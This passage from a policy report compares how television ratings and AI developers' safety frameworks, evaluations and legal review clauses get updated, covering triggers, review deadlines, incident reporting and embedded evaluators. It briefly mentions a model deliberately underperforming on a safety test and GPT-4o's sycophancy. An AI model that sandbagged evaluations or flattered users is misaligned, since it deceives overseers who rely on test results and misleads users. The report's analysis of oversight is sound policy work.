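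The British government also responded to the scandal, saying on January 12 that it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. Parliament had already passed the law in 2025, so the scandal affected its timing more than its content. The offence applies to the people who make the images and doesn't set rules for how developers test their models.

The more relevant British proposal came in November 2025, two months before the public outcry over Grok. The government proposed letting approved developers and child protection organisations test whether AI models could produce images of child sexual abuse. Making such an image is a crime even for a tester, so the law had prevented people from checking models directly. Monitoring by specialists had led to the proposal. The government cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes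 abuse images, whose reports of AI-generated material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

### The triggers compared

The table groups the main changes by their most likely trigger. Some changes had more than one trigger, and the delays depend on which early warning counts as the first.

| Trigger | Changes | Effect | Delay from first public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | OpenAI's sycophancy tests | Added | 18 months from Sharma's paper; one week from the update |
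| Complaint | Limits on Grok's images | Restricted the product, with no announced test | About 8 months |
| Lawsuit, with earlier internal work | OpenAI's emotional reliance and mental health tests | Added | Almost 15 months from OpenAI's warning; 62 days from the Raine lawsuit |
| Internal finding | Anthropic 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.3; Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.1 | Mixed | Mostly impossible to date |
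| Comments from readers | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarified | At most 37 days |
| Outside research | British proposal on testing for abuse images | Would allow new tests | Unclear |
| Scheduled review | None clearly identified | None | Not applicable |
| Law | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*; possibly Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added | About 10 months and 2 months after the EU code |
| Competition | Anthropic 3.0; part of OpenAI 2 | Loosened | Not applicable |

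The table omits versions 3.2 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic did not say what prompted version 3.2, and the "discussion" mentioned in its explanation of version 3.4 could have been inside or outside the company. Version 2.0 could also belong under scheduled review, since it followed a review of the policy's first year, but Anthropic attributed the changes to what it had found rather than to the date.

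Complaints prompted the clearest additions for harms that users could see, while internal findings led to most changes to the rules on weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. This is consistent with complaints giving limited warning of harms that users can't see. It doesn't show that internal findings are a reliable substitute, because they led to several of the loosest provisions as well as some of the strictest.

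The sample is small, with twelve framework revisions from three companies and a handful of other cases. Nine of the fifteen framework versions come from Anthropic, which also explains its changes in more detail than the other companies do. Its reasons are therefore easier to classify, and its retreats are easier to find.

Companies also report what prompted their own changes, and they have reasons to prefer some explanations. Attributing a new test to research sounds better than admitting that a lawsuit forced it, especially while the lawsuit is in court. A company that loosens a rule may prefer to cite experience rather than commercial pressure. Dates can rule out some causes, such as the seven lawsuits filed after OpenAI's announcement, but they can't show what OpenAI would have done if Adam Raine's parents had not sued.

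## Why are criteria revised late, and do the same causes act on AI evaluation?

Television's record is a useful guide to AI only if the causes that delayed revisions to its criteria also act on AI standards. One of the five likely causes, that companies write the criteria they are tested against, clearly applies to AI. Three others apply in part. The fifth, the wish to keep results comparable over time, has not stopped AI developers from changing their tests. AI also differs from television in ways that make long delays less likely but more dangerous.

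### The rated companies write the criteria

A network that helps write the rating criteria has little reason to make them stricter. A new descriptor helps parents but may drive away the network's viewers and advertisers. In 1998 critics complained that the industry held 19 of the Monitoring Board's 24 seats. The FCC replied that the five advocates would provide "an important voice for non-industry interests", but the industry members could still outvote them.

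There is so much television that some self-rating is hard to avoid. When the networks promised ratings in 1996, *Television networks agree to rate television programming* (Cederqvist, 1996) compared about 700 films a year, or 1,200 hours, with more than 600,000 hours of programmes on an average cable system.

AI developers have the same conflict of interest, since a stricter threshold can delay a product. But they revise their criteria often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made twelve revisions in under three years, and removed or relaxed something in at least half of them. The television industry may leave its criteria alone because they rarely burden a network much. An AI threshold becomes more likely to delay a product as models approach it, which gives the developer a reason to rewrite it.

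This cause therefore also acts on AI evaluation, although it predicts the direction of changes better than their timing. Delay is most likely when a new test would burden the company without benefiting it. OpenAI, for example, did not promise to test for sycophancy until users had ridiculed GPT-4o.

The excuse that there is too much to review doesn't apply to AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models. Outside testers could examine every major release from these three companies.

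### A settlement can remove the threat of law

The television industry added descriptors in 1997 because Congress was threatening to legislate, and key legislators promised a moratorium in return. It had hoped to avoid such a law from the start. According to Cederqvist, writing in 1996, the industry had calculated that its own rating system "would dissuade government involvement".

Three economists, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model of how firms regulate themselves to head off a law. Their main example was pollution, but they listed the control of entertainment content as another. The model has three stages:

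1. Firms choose how far to restrain themselves.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government decides what else to require.
3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever restraints now apply.

Firms look ahead to the second stage when they make their choice in the first. Let V be the voluntary restraint and L the extra restraint that a law would add. U is how well off a consumer is at a given level of restraint, m is what each consumer would spend on lobbying, and f is each consumer's share of the cost of organising. Consumers stay out of politics if:

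U(V) ≥ U(V + L) − m − f

Firms can therefore offer less than a law would require, as long as the difference isn't worth the cost of a campaign.

Suppose that a law would leave parents with ratings worth 100 to them, and that campaigning for it would cost them 50. If the industry offers ratings worth 40, parents will campaign, because they expect to end up with 50. If it offers ratings worth 60, they will accept. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the law would be equally good in both cases.)

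The result depends on how much it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is very high, consumers can't make a credible threat and firms do nothing. If it is very low, firms may find it too expensive to keep consumers out of politics. Firms restrain themselves when the cost is between these extremes, and over a wider range of costs if they can coordinate. In 1997, Lieberman and three other senators proposed a bill to let broadcasters and cable companies coordinate by restoring their exemption from antitrust law. LLRX reported that supporters of content ratings saw the bill as an attempt to delay the ratings.

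Maxwell and his co-authors tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not regulate. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases. This supports the idea that firms respond to the threat of a law, although membership is an indirect measure of that threat.

Later experiments found a similar effect on the people who might demand a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part.

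The history of television ratings fits the model only loosely. The industry's first offer, ratings based on age alone, did not satisfy parents' groups, so the industry had to make a better one. The model also covers a single round and treats the voluntary measures as binding, so it can't show what happens as a standard ages. But the example above suggests that once parents have accepted ratings worth 60, the value of those ratings can fall to 50 before a new campaign becomes worthwhile. During a moratorium it can fall further, because a campaign has little chance of producing a law.

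The model also has conditions under which self-regulation leaves both firms and consumers better off than a fight over a law would, partly because they avoid the cost of lobbying. However, this assumes consumers can see what the firms have done. Many parents could not tell how well the ratings worked, so they may have settled for less than they realised. AI users know even less about a developer's tests than parents knew about the ratings.

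### The FCC's lost power

The Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA agree with Free Press that the FCC's power to write its own guidelines lapsed in March 1998, when the FCC accepted the industry's system. The wording of the 1996 Act supports them. The power was due to take effect after a year, "but only if" the FCC found the industry's rules unacceptable, and it found them acceptable. On this reading, the FCC gave up its means of insisting on improvements in the same March 1998 order in which it wrote that it expected them.

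AI companies have not reached a settlement like this. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026), barring states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). States were still adding to the pressure on developers. A safety bill for advanced models had recently passed in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

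The evidence best supports a length of three years for the 1997 moratorium too. But after 1998, no regulator had clear power to make the television industry change its criteria, whereas the AI draft would have required large developers to disclose and address catastrophic risks.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). After seven weeks of feedback, they had narrowed the parts that override state law, according to a press release on the website Capitol Releases. The bill would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

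The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblower reports matter because employees can see problems with tests that users can't.

A separate Senate draft would go further by letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in court. Stan reported in September that this draft would also override state AI laws, and that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

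The effect of a federal law would depend on who could change its requirements later. If Congress overrode state laws and gave nobody the power to update the federal rules, AI would be in much the same position as television after March 1998. If the law instead let a regulator block models, developers would stay under pressure after it passed. Congress also can't remove the pressure that European rules put on developers. Those rules have already led OpenAI to cover manipulation in a second framework. This cause therefore applies to AI only in part, because the threat of law influences developers but no settlement has removed it.

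### Equipment can fix the categories

A new descriptor is of little use if a television's V-chip can't recognise it. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) required sets to respond to the television and film ratings, but not to any others. A group called OKTV wanted to offer independent ratings based on medical and social research, and asked for sets that could accept them. Manufacturers objected that this would make televisions more expensive and confuse parents. The FCC agreed with the manufacturers, but encouraged them to allow for other systems where practical.

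Some early V-chips may therefore have been unable to use a new category. Manufacturers also took 18 to 24 months to design a television, so televisions that met changed requirements would have been slow to reach shops.

In a 2004 order, the FCC acknowledged concerns that the ratings were "hard-wired" into digital televisions (Federal Register, 2004). Digital broadcasts can carry a rating table, which tells the television what the categories are. The FCC required new sets to be able to read either an updated table or a separate one for a new system. Broadcasters could keep sending the original table, so older sets would still work.

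The change led to a commercial dispute. Tri-Vision, a Canadian company with a patent on relevant technology, expected a "windfall" from television makers. The manufacturers' trade association asked the FCC to check Tri-Vision's licensing terms and to limit the requirement to one alternative rating system, according to TV Technology's *Tri-Vision Responds to CEA Petition on DTV V-Chip Implementation*. The regulation still has the broader wording, which requires digital sets to "be able to respond to changes in the content advisory rating system", according to the official online text in the eCFR, *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*.

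The detailed requirements for digital sets took effect on March 15, 2006, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The industry has added no descriptors in the 20 years since. Equipment may have discouraged changes before 2006, but it can't explain the later delay. Equipment may also help explain why the industry could add descriptors so easily in 1997, since manufacturers did not have to include V-chips until 1999 and the change made no televisions obsolete.

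An AI test is software, so a developer can replace it within weeks without waiting for customers to buy new equipment. OpenAI replaced some of its alignment tests this quickly. A number in a statute is harder to change, because legislators may have to pass another law unless they have let a regulator adjust it.

Some numbers will also go out of date faster than others. California and New York define catastrophic risk partly as harm to more than 50 people, and harm on that scale will be just as serious in ten years. The EU's training compute threshold is less durable because inference-time scaling can make models more capable without more training compute. This cause could therefore act on thresholds set in law, though it doesn't act on developers' own tests.

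### Stable criteria keep results comparable

Changing criteria has drawbacks. If the criteria stay the same, parents who learn what TV-14 means can use that knowledge for years, and researchers can compare old and new programmes against the same rules. The film board's changes from M to GP to PG show how confusing even a new name can be. In its 1998 order on the V-chip, the FCC accepted that extra rating systems could make televisions harder for parents to set up. But unchanged wording doesn't guarantee comparable ratings, as evidence of ratings creep in films suggests.

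AI developers also lose information when they change a test. Suppose one model scores 80% on a biology test and its successor scores 50% on a harder replacement. The developer can't tell from these scores which model is more capable, but can find out by giving the older model the new test. If the older model scores 30%, the successor is better at the skills being tested.

Running the old and new tests together takes extra work, but it lets developers update a standard and still track the trend. Once every model scores close to 100% on the old test, that test is of little use for comparing them. Comparability is therefore a good reason to overlap tests, but it doesn't explain delay in AI, where developers have changed their tests anyway.

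### Free speech and disagreement over values

American free-speech law makes it hard for the government to impose a television rating. The trade associations cite two 1970 court rulings that stopped governments from writing the film industry's private ratings into law, and a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a state's restrictions on video games. Some broadcasters objected even to the voluntary system. According to LLRX, Robert Johnson, the president of BET, argued in 1997 that the ratings violated free speech and that Congress had coerced the industry into creating them.

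These rulings restrict governments, so the industry could still add a category itself. However, when parents disagree about a subject, any decision will anger some of them. A label for gender identity would offend one group, and a rule that identity doesn't affect the rating would offend another. Doing nothing also favours one side, but it is easier to defend.

The most severe AI dangers cause less disagreement of this kind. Few people, whatever their politics, want a chatbot to help someone make a biological weapon. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are both negotiating the Senate draft, and Cruz has said they are working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

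People disagree more about where persuasion becomes manipulation, or what counts as unfair treatment of a group. Bengio and colleagues found that safety frameworks cover these subjects far less often than weapons. Developers may have left these harms out because they seemed less severe or were harder to measure, so the pattern doesn't prove that developers were avoiding controversy.

Free-speech law could also make it harder for the US government to require limits on persuasive content than to require tests of whether AI models help with weapons. This cause applies in part to AI evaluation, because it can delay standards for disputed harms, but it is a poor reason to delay standards for weapons.

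### Two general explanations for late rules

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects many technologies. Early on, people don't know enough about a technology's possible harms to regulate it well. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects become evident only as people use the technology widely and build it into social and economic life, and by then it is harder to control.

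Television ratings followed this pattern. The industry could change them fairly easily in July 1997, but the first systematic studies of their faults appeared in 1998, after the FCC had accepted the system and while manufacturers were preparing to build it into televisions. AI developers try to avoid the dilemma by testing models before release, while they can still withhold them. This works only as far as the tests predict what will happen in use.

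Another explanation is the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a technology policy blog post, calls this the best description of the problem. The pacing problem explains little about the television criteria, which had gaps from the start and cover material that changes slowly. It fits AI better, since models gain new abilities every few months.

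Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) objects that this way of thinking treats technology as an outside force, even though people decide how it develops. The objection is partly right about AI, because the companies that write the standards also control their own pace. OpenAI showed this when it paused some of its work with Astra. But one company can't slow its rivals, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone.

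### How AI differs from television

Delay is more harmful for AI because the technology changes so quickly that a standard can become outdated before people finish debating it. But rapid progress also makes some faults obvious, because when every new model scores highly on a test, the developer can see that the test no longer works, even if no user has complained. Television networks get no such signal from ratings, so a network can keep assigning TV-PG for 30 years without learning that the category is too broad.

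Measurement can also settle some disputes about AI. If a model outscores experts on a virology test, people can still disagree about how dangerous the model is, but not about whether the test is too easy to rule out the danger. No measurement could settle the argument over a gender identity label on TV shows. Measurement is less useful for dangers that are hard to test, such as help with new kinds of weapon, on which Anthropic's expert chemists disagreed.

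Outside evaluators can challenge a developer's conclusions before anything goes wrong, as METR did over Anthropic's automated research threshold, but they need the developer's cooperation to do this well. Dale Kunkel's team could check television ratings by recording programmes, whereas METR needs access to unreleased models and private data to judge what is happening inside a developer.

Developers revise their standards so often that AI criteria are unlikely to stay unchanged for 30 years, but a company can use a revision to weaken a threshold.

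The largest difference between television and AI is how much harm a mistake can do. A standard that changes only after a failure has to allow at least one. In television, that might be a child watching a violent programme with the wrong rating, and the network can correct the rating before the next broadcast, but in AI it could be an attack that kills many people.

A yearly review can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing in most years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missed danger would cost $1 billion and that a yearly review would reduce the chance of missing it from 3% to 1%. The review would prevent an average of $20 million in losses each year, so it would be worth doing even if it cost several million dollars.

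Higher stakes should also make it harder for AI companies to head off a law with modest promises. In the model by Maxwell and his co-authors, people have more reason to campaign for a law when it would protect them from greater harm. But people have to know about the danger first, and for a capability that nobody has yet misused, most of the evidence comes from tests the developers run themselves.

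## What keeps a standard current, and what do AI rules already provide?

Standards tend to stay current when a date or an event forces a review, and when someone outside the responsible body can insist on it. AI rules now contain several such arrangements, mostly yearly reviews. Many of the first deadlines have not arrived, and the European Union missed its first one by more than nine months.

### How rare is planned revision?

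McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched US regulation for programmes that revise their own rules as knowledge improves, a practice they call planned adaptation. A programme qualifies only if the regulator commits in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and someone gathers new evidence for that review.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 candidates, and five qualified: air-quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. More than half of the 32 failed because the researchers couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out its plan, or because the plan didn't affect the substance of any rule. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had happened.

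Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence, but collecting it did not always lead to changes. The US road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result. The television Monitoring Board's surveys of parents have similarly led to little or no change in the rating criteria.

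The survey was exploratory, so there may be more than five such programmes. But people had suggested many of the 32 as likely examples, so planned adaptation is probably even rarer in regulation as a whole.

Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid re-examining their rules. Companies may resist a rule that could soon be softened, changing a rule can look like weakness, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones. In the most prominent cases, Congress or another outsider imposed the reviews. All five programmes also kept the people who assess the evidence separate from those who decide whether to change the rule.

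### Review by a legal deadline

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants at least every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, an independent committee checks the summary, and EPA officials then advise the agency's head whether to change the limits.

These reviews have changed what the EPA measures as well as the limits it sets. Its early rules on particulates (soot and dust) counted all suspended particles. As studies linked smaller particles to more illness, the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues doubt that the change would have come as easily without scheduled reviews, because researchers and their funders have little reason to study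 a question that a regulator treats as settled.

However, the EPA often misses the deadline. In 1994 a federal court found that the agency had not reviewed the science on particulates for almost 12 years. It held that the EPA had "nullified" the scheme Congress designed, according to a legal reporter's summary, ELR's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994). The EPA proposed to finish its review in December 1998. The court ordered it to finish by January 1997, and saved time by cutting out a White House review and limiting public comment to 60 days.

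The next particulate standard was also late. Environmental groups sued in 2003, and the EPA issued the standard in October 2006, four years after the legal deadline, according to Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013). In a separate case over carbon monoxide, the EPA conceded that it had violated its duty, and the two sides disputed only how much more time it should get, according to a court order published by ELR.

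*The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines of all kinds and found that the EPA missed 84% of those with a fixed date, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a free-market advocacy group that generally opposes environmental regulation, but the court cases also suggest that the EPA often misses its deadlines.

By April 2026, five of the six reviews were overdue. Each due date in the table is five years after the review date given in Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's summary.

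| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due | Result of last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 | Kept the 1971 standard |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 | Kept the 2008 standard |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 | Kept the 2010 standard |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 | Kept the 2010 standard |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 | Kept the 2015 standard |

Environmental groups would normally sue to force these reviews. Jenner & Block found no such lawsuits in April, and explained that the groups expected the current administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. A legal deadline therefore works only while someone who can enforce it wants the review.

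The sixth pollutant shows that a deadline can also be used to argue against revising sooner. In February 2024 the EPA tightened its limit for fine particles to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, less than four years after it had decided to keep the previous limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, challenged the change in court, and under a new administration the EPA asked the court to strike it down. The court refused in June 2026, as King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*. In August the Chamber asked the Supreme Court to rule that the EPA can't revise a standard between the five-yearly reviews without first completing a full scientific review. A House committee has approved a bill that would lengthen the review cycle to ten years, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*.

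Even so, the five-year rule has produced far more than television's arrangements have. The EPA has completed reviews of all six pollutants, tightened some standards and relaxed others. When it left a standard unchanged, it had to look at the evidence and give reasons.

### Review dates in AI rules

AI rules set shorter review intervals than the Clean Air Act does. The EU dates below come from *Article 112*, the AI Act's review clause, as published online by the European Commission.

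| Rule | What comes up for review | Interval | First deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | Yearly | August 2025 | No, published May 2026 |
| EU AI Act | New areas of high-risk use, transparency duties, supervision | Four years | August 2028 | Not yet due |
| EU AI Act | The whole law | Four years | August 2029 | Not yet due |
| EU code of practice | Each developer's safety framework | 12 months at most | Varies by developer | No full public record |
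| EU code of practice | Reports on a developer's most capable models | Six months at most | Varies by model | No full public record |
| California's SB 53 | Each large developer's framework | Yearly | Around January 2027 | Not yet due |
| California's SB 53 | The state's definitions of the models and developers covered | Yearly | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each large developer's framework | Yearly | After the law takes effect in January 2027 | Not yet due |
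| Anthropic's policy | Risk report | Three to six months | August 2026 | Report published that month |

The code's entries have no clear answer because developers send their assessments to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce a risk. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code itself "as appropriate", but sets no date.

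In June 2025 the Commission postponed the EU's first yearly review to the autumn because rules on general-purpose AI were more urgent, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*. The review appeared on May 20, 2026, about ten weeks before the second was due. The Commission had put its questions to national governments in May and June 2025, so their answers were almost a year old by then. At the faster rate of progress, the length of tasks AI models can handle would have grown eightfold in that time.

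Most of the governments at those meetings saw no need to change the list of banned practices, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The bans had applied only since February 2025, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026, so there was little experience to learn from. Many governments gave a similar answer about the list of high-risk uses, partly because they were still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on it. The Commission had missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for those guidelines, according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*.

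One government suggested banning AI systems designed to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws already covered the danger but marked it for further monitoring.

In March 2026, two months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, the Commission acknowledged a bigger gap when it told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Act's existing bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers and governments were already pushing to ban them in separate talks on amending the Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). Those talks produced an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on July 8. The demand for new bans reached the negotiators before the Commission published its first scheduled review.

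The yearly duty also leaves out the EU's training compute threshold for the most capable models. Inference-time scaling has made this threshold less reliable, and the Commission can change it, but the Act doesn't require a yearly check.

### A published timetable of harder tests

Car safety tests can be made harder without taking manufacturers by surprise. Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first crash-test results in 1997. It announces years in advance what a car will need for five stars. After introducing a single overall rating in 2009, it raised the requirements roughly every two years. In its 2022 plan, *Vision 2030*, it moved to a three-year cycle starting in 2026.

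The Fiat Punto shows how much the requirements rose. It earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005. Fiat was still selling it in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars.

The American programme is older but has changed more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began it in 1978, introduced star ratings for 1994 models and last overhauled the ratings for 2011 models. It proposed another overhaul in December 2015 but never completed it. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to publish a ten-year plan. The agency published it in November 2024 and added four driver-assistance technologies to the programme, starting with 2026 models, then postponed the change to 2027 models. The gap between the 2011 overhaul and this change is 16 model years, during which Euro NCAP raised its requirements several times.

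A timetable suits car makers because they need years to redesign a car and want high star ratings. An AI developer has no such reason to welcome a harder test for dangerous abilities. If its model does well, the developer may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so an easier test that the model fails could be more convenient. But an old test that every model passes can't help the developer rule out the danger.

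Tests of safeguards are closer to crash tests. A developer would gladly advertise that its model resisted more attempts at misuse than a rival's, and a testing body could announce that the attacks will become harder each year. It would have to keep the actual attacks secret, or developers could train their models to resist only those. Neither the EU Act nor the California law contains a timetable for making tests harder.

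### Triggers for replacing a test

A trigger starts a review when a specified event occurs, such as a score passing a set level, so a standard doesn't have to wait for its next scheduled review. It works only if it measures the right thing. In the US, extra weeks of unemployment benefit begin automatically when unemployment in a state is high enough. The original trigger counted only people drawing ordinary benefits. By the recession of the early 1990s, those people made up a smaller share of the unemployed, and few states reached the trigger despite widespread job losses. In 1992 Congress let states use the total unemployment rate instead.

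Safety frameworks already use triggers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Triggers for replacing the test itself are much less developed. The EU code requires a developer to reassess its framework early if it has good reason to think that something has seriously undermined the framework, but leaves that judgment to the developer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies combine reviews every three or six months with "if-then" triggers set in advance, so that certain new abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Nobody has tested this proposal in practice.

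Evaluators would have to set the trigger for replacing a test lower than they might expect. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose by about 6.6 percentage points a month until it reached 97.6%, and METR took about eight months to replace its time-horizon tasks. If scores on a safety test rose that fast and a replacement took that long, evaluators would need to start writing it when the best model reached about 45%. If they waited for 90%, they would have no useful test for almost seven months.

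Scores don't rise this steadily, so it would be safer to keep a harder test in reserve. A trigger can also fail because a model deliberately underperforms or the developer hasn't tried hard enough to get its best performance. A fixed review date is a useful backstop in both cases.

### Automatic expiry

An expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Texas has applied such clauses to state agencies since 1977. An agency is usually reviewed every 12 years and closes unless the legislature votes to keep it, so legislators can't easily ignore the review.

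A deadlock can make a rule lapse even when most people still want it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks, lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a budget dispute. Congress revived it in November, but only temporarily.

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year, but only while the Commission has the power to change that list. This power runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either objected, the existing list would still bind companies, but the Commission would no longer have to review it each year.

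For dangerous AI abilities, it would make more sense for test results to expire. Suppose a finding that a model is below a biology threshold is valid for six months. After that, the developer has to apply the stronger safeguards until someone retests the model. A missed review would then make the rules stricter, so the developer would have a commercial reason to demand reviews. This would help with the Clean Air Act's current problem that nobody wants to sue. But a busy evaluator might renew results without looking closely.

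### Keeping the principle apart from the test

Legislators can write a lasting principle into law and leave the details to a body that can change them faster. The Clean Air Act requires limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". That wording stayed the same while the EPA changed the size of particle it measured and the amount it allowed.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission add or change entries on its list of high-risk uses without new legislation. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. According to the European Commission, a new use has to fall within one of eight areas already in the Act and pose at least as much risk as the uses on the list. Adding a ninth area or changing a ban takes new legislation. California's law is less flexible, because the state's Department of Technology can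 recommend new definitions every year but only the legislature can adopt them.

Developers' frameworks are the most flexible, since a company such as Anthropic can replace a test without amending its policy. But a developer could also switch to an easier test for biological misuse and still keep its promise to test for it. Readers can check for this if the developer publishes each change and the results of both the old and new tests, as OpenAI did with its alignment tests.

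Rules that allow updates also need someone with a duty to make them. Digital televisions have been able to read new rating categories since 2006, but the industry hasn't added any.

### Incident reporting

Reports of accidents and near misses can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Aviation has the best record of using them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident in the US, studies near misses and looks for patterns in a database of past accidents. It can't change the rules, so it makes public recommendations to the regulator and others. By the time of McCray and colleagues' survey, it had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the recipients had carried out over 80% of them.

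Congress made the Board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because of a scandal over the DC-10 airliner. Cargo doors on some of the planes had failed in flight in 1974, and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of having resisted the Board's advice on the problem.

The system for monitoring drug safety was weaker. Before reporting a side effect, a doctor had to suspect the drug, question their own choice of treatment and find time to file a report. These obstacles resemble the ones that stop parents from complaining about ratings. After news of serious side effects from the painkiller Vioxx, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that regulators review all the evidence on each new drug once it had been on sale for five years. Regulators would then not have to rely on doctors' reports.

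AI developers now have deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities:

| Rule | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code: death | 10 days |
| EU code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
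| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

These rules get information to officials quickly, but they don't require anyone to revise a test afterwards. California's emergency services office will publish an anonymised summary of reports each year, starting in 2027. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that poor use of post-incident reviews to improve safeguards was among the clearest weaknesses.

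Trout and colleagues suggest two additions for the US. Companies would have to disclose severe AI incidents publicly, as listed companies already do for cyberattacks, and NIST would run a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest. Their model for the database is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to it can usually avoid a penalty. They also point to a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors, which helped reduce deaths sharply. Pooling could be especially useful for AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault that one customer discovers may affect thousands of others.

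But incident reports give no warning of a capability that nobody has misused. This matters in the EU, where the Commission consulted incident databases for its first review and requires "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before it adds a high-risk use. Such a risk is easier to demonstrate when the harm has already happened.

### Outside evaluators with standing access

An outside evaluator who is always present can notice that a test has stopped working without waiting for an incident or for the developer's next report. Banking supervisors have long placed examiners inside large banks for this reason. A known weakness is that examiners can grow too close to the bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were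 afraid to speak up.

Anthropic itself made the comparison with bank examiners in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

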